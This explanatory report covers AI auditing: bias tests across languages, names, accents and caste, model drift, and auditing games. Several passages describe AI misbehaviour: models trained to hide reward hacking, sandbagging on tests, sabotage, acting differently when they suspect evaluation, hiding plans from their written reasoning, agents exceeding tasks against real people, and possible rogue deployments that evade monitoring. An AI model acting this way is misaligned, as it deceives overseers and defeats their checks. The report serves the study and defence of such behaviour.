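Five rounds can be enough to detect a difference when it is total. When asked whether Marine Le Pen's party is pro-Russian, Grok 4.6 opened all five French answers with "no" and all five Ukrainian answers with "yes". If language made no difference, five "yes" and five "no" answers would divide perfectly by language only once in 126 times. This evidence is weaker because the search covered seven models and 23 audits, so one or two such splits might turn up by luck. The answers also disagreed less than their opening words suggest. Both versions described the party's ties to Russia, and the French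 one used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian".

Counting across questions gives a firmer result. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the saved search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. Half of the 14 came from Mistral's model, so they are not 14 independent cases, and Policy Genome cautions that a link in the results doesn't prove the model read the page. Still, the 14 answers were spread across five of the ten questions tested with web search.

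### When one detail is several

Changing the language of a prompt changes every word in it, so an auditor can't tell which word mattered. Changing only a name causes a milder version of this problem, because names also suggest class, age and religion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues that compared different ways of signalling the same group across 14.8 million prompts. The signals had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses, and the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal. An audit that relies on names alone could therefore miss a bias that appears when users mention their religion or home town.

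Test results can also depend on whether the model rates applicants or ranks them. In a preregistered replication covering hiring, lending and medical triage, which the same paper cites, Vohra and Ravikiran found that this choice had effects comparable to those of the applicants' demographics, and that none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Yet the University of Washington reports that three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés. These results needn't conflict. A model that consistently valued one name at 7.01 and another at 7.00 would rank the first on top every time, while its ratings in whole numbers would show no gap. Rankings are the better test if an employer will interview only the top few candidates, but they exaggerate the bias if everyone above a pass mark advances.

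Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, instead removed signals from what models write. They had 12 models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4, complete sentences and write stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations, producing 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese. An automated system picked out cultural markers such as Thanksgiving, croissants or an abacus, and a Claude model scored from 1 to 7 how relevant each marker was to each of the three cultural contexts. In every combination of language and genre, the markers' average score was highest for the context linked to the language of the text, by 2.4 to 4.8 points. This lead could be mistaken for evidence that the models understand all three cultures.

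To see how much depended on wording and names, Feng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict each marker's original language. It was right 99.1% of the time on the original text, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after they also masked the names. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. About two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over random guessing therefore came from features that a model can reproduce without much understanding, such as writing in Chinese or calling a character Monsieur Léon.

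That fraction is probably an overestimate. The masking also covered places, events and works of art, and a story that puts Thanksgiving in the right month contains some real knowledge. The researchers also tested markers in isolation, and only 6.6% of the stories and articles contained any. But the check takes little effort, and an auditor should run it before crediting a model with adapting to a culture.

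Another of their tests shows why paired prompts are harder to write in some languages. They deleted names and direct gender terms from stories, then had a classifier guess the main character's gender. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from 0.999 to 0.634 on English stories. It fell only from 0.998 to 0.994 on French stories, because French adjectives and participles also mark gender. An auditor who wants to change a French applicant from a man to a woman has to revise the whole text, and a missed ending could affect the model's answer.

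### Accents and caste

An accent can convey a speaker's origin even if the words don't. In a study released in November 2026, University of Washington researchers had models, including two from Google and one from OpenAI, score English speech in American, British, Chinese, Indian and Nigerian accents. The settings were job interviews, conference presentations and tests of spoken English. The models' rankings generally varied with the accent.

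A gap in the interviews would be hard to justify if the answers were equally good. A gap in the English tests needs more interpretation, since examiners may legitimately consider how easily listeners can follow a speaker. Accents are also harder to isolate than names, because two speakers differ in pace and pitch too. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reported a more reassuring result, finding speech models fairly robust to speakers' demographic traits, but highly sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. An auditor who didn't vary the order could mistake its effect for an effect of the speaker's traits.

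Tests designed around American categories can miss caste. *Sima AIunty* (2026) used real matrimonial profiles and varied the candidate's caste and income. Models from five families, including GPT, Gemini and BharatGPT, rated each match for social acceptance, marital stability and cultural compatibility. On average, they rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings fell as the distance between the two castes in the traditional hierarchy grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits, the group at the bottom.

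The models rated these matches from the perspective of a bride or groom of a stated caste. A low score for social acceptance may therefore be an accurate prediction of a family's reaction rather than a sign that the model endorses it. A matchmaking service that sorted candidates by these scores would disadvantage Dalits either way. An auditor could separate prediction from preference by repeating the test with the model as a neutral adviser and checking whether the penalty remains.

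Bias is easier to identify in hiring, because an applicant's caste should not affect the decision. The University of Washington (2024) tested eight models in hiring conversations about race and caste, and seven produced significant amounts of biased text, particularly about caste.

### One audit, three times in 13 months

Even a careful test with enough queries can go out of date because of configuration drift. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) repeated one audit to see how far its results still held. The test case was an AI tool for screening investments. Each model read a short pitch for a language-learning app, along with the founder's name and university, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros.

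Facchini used 36 names, three female and three male for each of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. The founder had studied either at an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or at a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities made 216 founders. Each model assessed every founder 25 times, for 5,400 calls per model in each run. Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and on 18 and 19 October 2026. The last round added five other pitches and brought the total to 248,400 calls.

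The table shows how much more the models invested in founders from elite universities when given the original pitch. The unit is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Developer | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.47 | GPT-4.1: 0.37 | GPT-4.1: 0.38 |
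| OpenAI | – | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.34 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.17 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 0.41 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.61 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 0.24 | V4 Pro: 0.77 | V4 Pro: 0.84 |
| Mistral | Large (2024): 0.23 | Large (2025): 0.51 | Large (2025): 0.57 |
| Anthropic | – | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.71 | Claude Fable 5.1: 0.88 |

The models favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs. This premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, which covered six pitches, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't call the premium unfair, since an investor may learn something useful from a founder's degree. The premium serves as a large, steady effect against which to measure change.

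Only one of the 2025 models, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Customers choose dated versions because they want a model that stays the same. GPT-4.1's elite premium fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and its treatment of different origins changed more. In 2025, it gave founders from all five other groups slightly more than it gave White Americans. In 2026, only the advantage for Roma founders was still distinguishable from zero, and the French advantage, previously the largest at 0.30, had disappeared.

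The evidence that the overall pattern changed is fairly good. A joint test of nine effects gave a *p*-value of 0.005, and most of the effects moved much less in the following five weeks than they had over the year. The evidence for any particular change is weaker, because no single change remained significant after correction for multiple testing when Facchini treated the 36 names, rather than the calls, as the units of analysis. Each origin group had only six names, a limit that more calls can't overcome. Facchini also did not check whether people associate the names with the intended groups, and the 2025 records don't include the label of the model that answered.

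Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. Its elite premium rose from about €37,000 to €71,000 in five weeks under the same version label. In October, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the rest took only 18, so Anthropic's servers may have been handling them differently. With just one repeat, Facchini can't tell whether this was a lasting change or normal variation between runs. The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose premium halved over the same five weeks but had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run.

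The premium persisted in the newer models, but its form changed. When DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders, it gave them about €30,000 more than other founders, while its successor gave them only €9,000 more. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. At Mistral, the gap in euros shrank slightly, but *d* more than doubled because the new model's amounts were less spread out. Whether Mistral's bias grew or shrank therefore depends on which measure the auditor chose beforehand.

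Facchini also examined what the five developers and Together AI, which hosts DeepSeek's models, promise their customers. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice before they retire a generally available model, but OpenAI gave three months for GPT-4.1 and Mistral gave three months for its 2024 model. Anthropic promises 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks, while Google states no minimum for its stable versions. These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit, and no contract guarantees that a model will stay the same.

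A model's retirement is at least visible. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced this in a changelog, but not in the model's responses. Smaller changes may have no date. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

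### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Facchini recommends auditing classes of models instead of single ones, recording which version produced each response, and repeating an audit whenever the model changes. New York City, by comparison, treats a bias audit of a hiring tool as valid for up to a year.

The case for auditing classes rests on the elite premium, which appeared in every developer's models. However, Facchini chose this effect partly because it was large and common to all of them, and developed the theory of persistent bias after seeing the results of the first two rounds. The effects of origin, which matter more for cultural bias, did not persist in GPT-4.1. A bank can use a class audit to learn which biases to look for in its next model, but not whether they will appear in the decision or the amount, or how large they will be, since the elite premium ranged from 0.17 to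 0.88.

Version records would have revealed Google's substitution if the response had included the name of the model that answered. They wouldn't have helped with Claude, whose label stayed the same while its results changed. Facchini accepts that fixed names are necessary but not sufficient, and sensibly suggests also recording a fingerprint of the server configuration. The study didn't collect fingerprints, so nobody knows whether one would have changed along with Claude's answers.

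Repeating the audit after each announced change is clearly better than waiting a year. But neither GPT-4.1's shift nor Claude's was announced, so neither would have triggered a new audit. Auditors therefore also need small scheduled checks, which fits the proposals for continuous monitoring. If calls were independent, about 1,500 new ones would have had an 80% chance of detecting Claude's move from 0.71 to 0.88. At the speed of Facchini's October run, those calls would take less than 20 minutes. An auditor who ran this check every week from the start would also learn how much the model normally varies, which Facchini's single repeat couldn't show.

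### Conversations, users and causes

Facchini's calls were all single messages with no history. Real users reveal their background gradually, and a model may react to it only later. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tests this with six versions of each conversation, from no hint of the user's background to an outright statement of it. Models often worked out the background but didn't use it, for instance when choosing units of measurement or a currency. A test with a single prompt can't separate working out the background from using it.

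Long conversations also undermine the paired test. If the model's first reply to Ibrahim is slightly cooler than its reply to Lars, a real Ibrahim would write something different next, and soon the two conversations would differ in dozens of ways. The auditor can script the user's side, which preserves the comparison but makes the exchanges stilted. Or she can let people or a second model improvise, and compare only how the conversations end. That would measure the total effect of the name but not show where in the conversation it arose.

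A gap in a model's answers also doesn't necessarily harm people. Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with help from simulated AI systems, some of them biased. Participants' choices showed little bias without AI suggestions but mirrored the system's bias when they received them. A small gap in the model could therefore affect hiring decisions, though people who knew the candidates or had more at stake might be less influenced by the suggestions.

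Counting the people affected requires records of real decisions. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) describes a Stanford-led study of applicants assessed through the hiring platform pymetrics. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if they had passed at the same rate as those from the most successful racial group for each position. Earlier audits looked at combined results and missed this. A paired-prompt test might miss it too. If a system gives higher scores for a trait that is less common among Asian applicants, swapping the name on an application doesn't change the score, so the test shows equal treatment even though the system rejects more Asian applicants.

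The auditor also can't trace a gap to its source inside the company. Facchini couldn't determine whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or only changed how its servers ran it. Someone with OpenAI's deployment records could probably find out in a day.

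## Experiments with planted faults: what access auditors need

Outside auditors usually lack deployment records, among other things. In 2024, critics argued that tests without deeper access are too weak for a rigorous audit. Other researchers have since tried to measure how much access helps by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it.

### What each kind of access could add

An auditor with black-box access can't rule out a failure, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds that she can't test a model separately from its filters. A developer who knows her questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. A chatbot might then treat loan applicants named Lars and Ibrahim alike in the usual test but give worse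 advice to a user who mentions Ramadan.

Fine-tuning, which means training a copy of the model a little further, can bring back behaviour that the developer suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training. To look for suppressed bias, an auditor could fine-tune a copy on a few hundred ordinary customer-service transcripts, as a bank might, and repeat the loan test. If a new gap appears, the developer may have hidden the bias without removing it. The auditor should try several sets of transcripts, since a single set could have introduced the gap.

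Activations can reveal what a model has inferred about a user even if its answer doesn't mention it. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects a model of pandering to users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is fairly strong evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. The same check would work for religion or caste, but mostly for ruling bias out. A model given the name Ibrahim will almost certainly represent something about it, but this doesn't prove that the name affects the model's loan advice. To test that, the auditor would have to alter those activations and see whether the advice changes.

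Training data and development records, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, help explain a bias. A search of the training text might show that most passages about Nigerian marriages come from foreign news reports about abuse. Comparing successive versions of the model could help separate the effects of training text from those of developers' values, which Tao and colleagues couldn't do. An auditor could place a model on the cultural map before and after human raters shaped its answers. If it moved towards Sweden, she would read the raters' instructions. A rule such as "prefer advice that respects the user's autonomy" could explain much of the individualist advice in the April audit, and the developer could defend the rule or change it.

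*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. Queries provide evidence about the particular system, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks for the developer. Google went further in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but their own case rests mainly on what deeper methods make possible and doesn't establish that auditors with more access find more.

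### Hiding a fault and looking for it

Researchers use auditing games to test what access auditors need. One team trains a model to have a fault, and other teams investigate without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the fault, it can score the auditors, which nobody can do when a model's faults are unknown.

In an early example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this aim. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers instead of doing what people want. Three of the four teams of human auditors found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. The 2025 study also introduced a technique that later auditors adopted, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A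 model trained to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it when it writes as the user.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game also included no fault-free models, so it couldn't measure how often the same teams would have reported a fault that wasn't there.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same model to AI agents. The agents could chat with it, analyse data and use tools for interpreting its internals. A single agent solved the game only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Human auditors might also do better if several people worked separately before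 comparing notes.

### Fourteen faults and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger game from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They planted 14 faults, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models with each fault, for a total of 56. Some models learned the fault from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers used two methods to train the models not to confess.

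The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if at least one guess was correct. This standard is generous, since a human auditor who made nine false accusations alongside a true one would have little credibility.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
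|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text outside the chat format; a second AI writes many varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages; a second AI writes the prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Auditor chooses the opening words of the model's reply; a second AI writes the prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the second AI | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
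| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The honesty tool hurt results because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The five white-box tools did better on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% where the fault came from documents and the training against confession was weaker, but lowered it by between three and four points where that training was stronger.

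These results weaken the case for white-box access, but less than the table suggests. A public chat window doesn't let a user choose the opening words of the reply or leave the chat format, so an auditor would need the developer to enable both. The investigator also used its tools poorly. It never tried raw text in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and a human expert might get more from activations. The benchmark didn't test access to training data or company records.

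How a fault got into the model mattered more than most of the tools. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know how a fault arose, so she can't tell which rate is closer to her own chance of finding it.

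### False accusations

That benchmark couldn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model, because every model in it had a planted fault. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (underperformed on purpose) on some tests. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd, harmless habits to attract suspicion.

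A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two models correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

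The probes were more useful than reading transcripts, although the harmless habits set off false alarms. Fine-tuning worked best. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. But honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do should ask for permission to fine-tune it, though she may never learn whether it was sandbagging.

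Taylor and colleagues tested one blue team on ten models, five of them from a practice game, which is too small a sample to estimate general success rates. Their red team was also trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. Models that don't conceal their faults are much easier to audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that one person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and cleared two benign ones. The test used Anthropic's own pre-release methods, so it doesn't show what an outsider with less access would have found.

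### From planted faults to cultural bias

Cultural bias is rarely deliberate, and it may be spread across thousands of small differences in wording and advice. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted faults may be easier to find than problems that emerge diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models' behaviour, also says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours will help with natural ones.

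But cultural bias is usually less well hidden. The investigator reliably found habits that appeared in ordinary replies, such as flattery, through chat alone. Survey comparisons showed the Western lean in much the same way. Auditors need deeper access mainly to explain such a visible lean, or to check whether a developer has suppressed it only on the published tests.

In the planted fault most like unequal treatment, the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat, because it had to think of claiming to work at Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it had the model write many user messages, some of the invented users mentioned Anthropic. By following up on this, the investigator found the fault in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

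An auditor could use the same technique to choose groups for a paired-prompt test. If the invented users often mention a particular caste or region, she could check how the model treats real users who mention it. However, the technique probably worked because Anthropic researchers featured so heavily in the model's special training. It might fail for a group that the model treats badly because the group rarely appears in the training data.

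Investigators in the games succeed by naming the fault, but an auditor of cultural bias often knows what to look for and has to measure how large the bias is and whom it affects. A more relevant game would plant a mild bias, such as slightly less thorough inheritance advice for people from one region, by changing a few training examples on each of many topics. Some models would not have the planted bias, and auditors would have to estimate its size in each one.

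Even that game would be hard to score, because the original model has its own biases. Sheshadri and colleagues left Llama's existing quirks in place and acknowledge that an investigator may report a real problem that nobody planted. The scoring would count that finding as a failure.

### The wrong copy, and models that notice the test

An auditor with deep access may be working on a test copy that differs from the product, so she should send some of the same questions through ordinary accounts and check that the answers are similar.

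Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its automated audit transcripts, an investigator with interpretability tools found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit is too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but may be too harsh if the model plays along with scenarios it considers fictional.

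Auditors can't count on the model's written reasoning to reveal its suspicions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the non-profit lab Transluce, says his team gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't.

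Transluce's experiment was in effect a paired-prompt test. It shows that a model's sensitivity to identity, which a bias audit tries to measure, can also distort the audit if the model works out that the user is an auditor. A model may well also recognise a pair of loan applications that differ only in the name as a test, because the format is familiar.

More realistic tests should help. Anthropic gave an automated auditor real hidden instructions, tools and code for its coding scenarios. With these, an AI judge mistook the test for the real transcript in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. A bias audit could similarly use the actual instructions given to a bank's chatbot, along with applications written the way customers write them.

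Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't help people anticipate new problems. That objection is serious for an audit of catastrophic risks but weaker for one of cultural bias, which may already affect users every day. However, real conversations don't come in matched pairs, so they can supplement the controlled test but not replace it.

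### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The weights could leak, and an auditor's notes on training methods could help a competitor. Sharing conversation logs would expose users, and an audit of cultural bias needs some of their most sensitive details, such as religion and national origin.

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without letting them take the weights away. Auditors could run their own analyses on the developer's servers through a special interface. Or they could write tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would run those tests on the real ones. It is hard to design an interface that is both flexible and secure, because some outputs that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

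Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on-site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. Relying on such summaries would be risky in a bias audit, since a model that misses an insult in a conversation would probably leave it out of the summary.

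Auditors who work on-site can also talk to staff, whom Chiodo considers more useful than a million documents. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and giving them access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo worries that evaluators with a desk and friends at a company would find it harder to criticise the company.

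A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner and produces signed proof of what code is running. It would let the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other without sharing an office. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a pilot by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. A researcher wrote a test using mock versions of the model and the questions. Anthropic and the institute approved the code, the enclave received the real model and questions in encrypted form, and only the researcher got the results.

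The process took 28 minutes, of which the transfer and computation took just over one. But the pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, instead of one of Anthropic's models. It also used five rows of a public biology dataset instead of the institute's secret questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer might want to hide. A frontier model would need many linked chips, and the timing of their communication could leak information. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on and run a joint test, but not that enclaves are ready for a frontier audit.

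An enclave would suit private bias tests, because the developer couldn't see the questions. It would be less suitable for investigations like those that worked in the auditing games, where auditors use each answer to choose the next question. If each of 40 follow-up tests needed another 27 minutes of discussion and approval, that would add 18 hours. Trask and colleagues name this approval process as a problem for future research. In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on such methods.

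Auditors also need good security of their own. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents with internet access went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring. Auditors rarely need to give a model such freedom when testing for bias, so bias tests should be easier to secure.

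### Permission to test

Even the best secure technology doesn't oblige a developer to give anyone access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release, although similar American organisations did.

Researchers with ordinary accounts may need permission too. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* describes a 2024 paper by 23 researchers and others, which found that terms of service at companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta often prohibited research into models' vulnerabilities. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* adds that companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but the developer then chooses who may examine it.

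The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed a safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. The safe harbour would protect them legally and practically, but would give them no more access to the model than any other customer has.

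In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a standard set of permissions and legal protections for AI researchers (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It helps only when the developer whose system is being studied adopts it. The same month, Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments and developers to create safe harbours, which would protect auditors only if they followed good practice, so that careless work wouldn't be excused.

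American researchers also worry about copyright law, which restricts bypassing digital locks. They asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the result as a partial success. The Office reviews such exemptions only every three years.

Many of these protections are modelled on security research, in which someone finds a vulnerability and reports it so that the company can fix it. A bias auditor may instead send 7,000 loan applications under invented names and find a gap of four percentage points, even though no single reply looks wrong. Before she starts, she should get written confirmation that automated queries from fictional customers count as good-faith research, because the company's misuse filters may flag them as fraud.

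## Assessments carried out with developers' cooperation

Beyond letting outsiders query their models, developers have shown some of them unpublished reports, let them question staff, and given them models before release. METR has described its arrangements in unusual detail, including the parts that limit its independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for this work, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. METR also uses the access and tokens for its own research and engineering, so it still has something to lose if a developer stops cooperating.

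### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of future models. They relied mainly on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

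Anthropic asked METR to judge the argument in its sabotage risk report and the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits.

METR began on 20 August with the unredacted draft. Anthropic also gave it an internal team's review of the draft, samples from its alignment tests, and evidence about the model's autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for writing about misaligned plans in its reasoning. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such plans out of its reasoning without giving them up, which would falsely reassure anyone who reads the reasoning.

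Anthropic first answered that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. METR asked for details, which didn't require access to the model's weights. The company then investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR had less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind each model. A company that wanted to mislead METR could probably have done so, as expected at AAL-1.

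METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and 3 significant and 9 minor issues in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, but some of the issues in the published version were new. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal "instinctively", without writing anything down. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the results. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

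The public can't see some technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, but METR read them and judged that Anthropic had good reasons to remove them. METR couldn't publish the completed checklist. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text for confidential information but made no changes.

The sabotage report expressly excluded politically biased content, but an auditor of cultural bias could use the same kind of checklist. For instance, the auditor could have a developer confirm that it had kept its published bias questions out of the training data, then put the same checklist questions to several engineers who hadn't seen the official answers.

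### METR's work in 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but nobody has it when deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic sent METR a revised report in March. In May, METR (2026) again published an original and an updated review, this time of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research.

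METR also began to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and asked whether AI agents there could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring.

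METR acknowledges the compromises behind this result. Until it approved the use of its non-public information, any of the four companies could have left the project without METR disclosing it. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a bank choosing between two developers would want such comparisons. Buck explains that comparisons put pressure on companies to improve but also give them more reason not to share private information.

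METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks at Anthropic, or roughly 1,100 hours. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's claim was narrower and much less certain.

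Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that the redactions mattered, but readers can't judge whether the missing evidence supports those conclusions. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. In this kind of arrangement, an assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion, and readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as an accusation.

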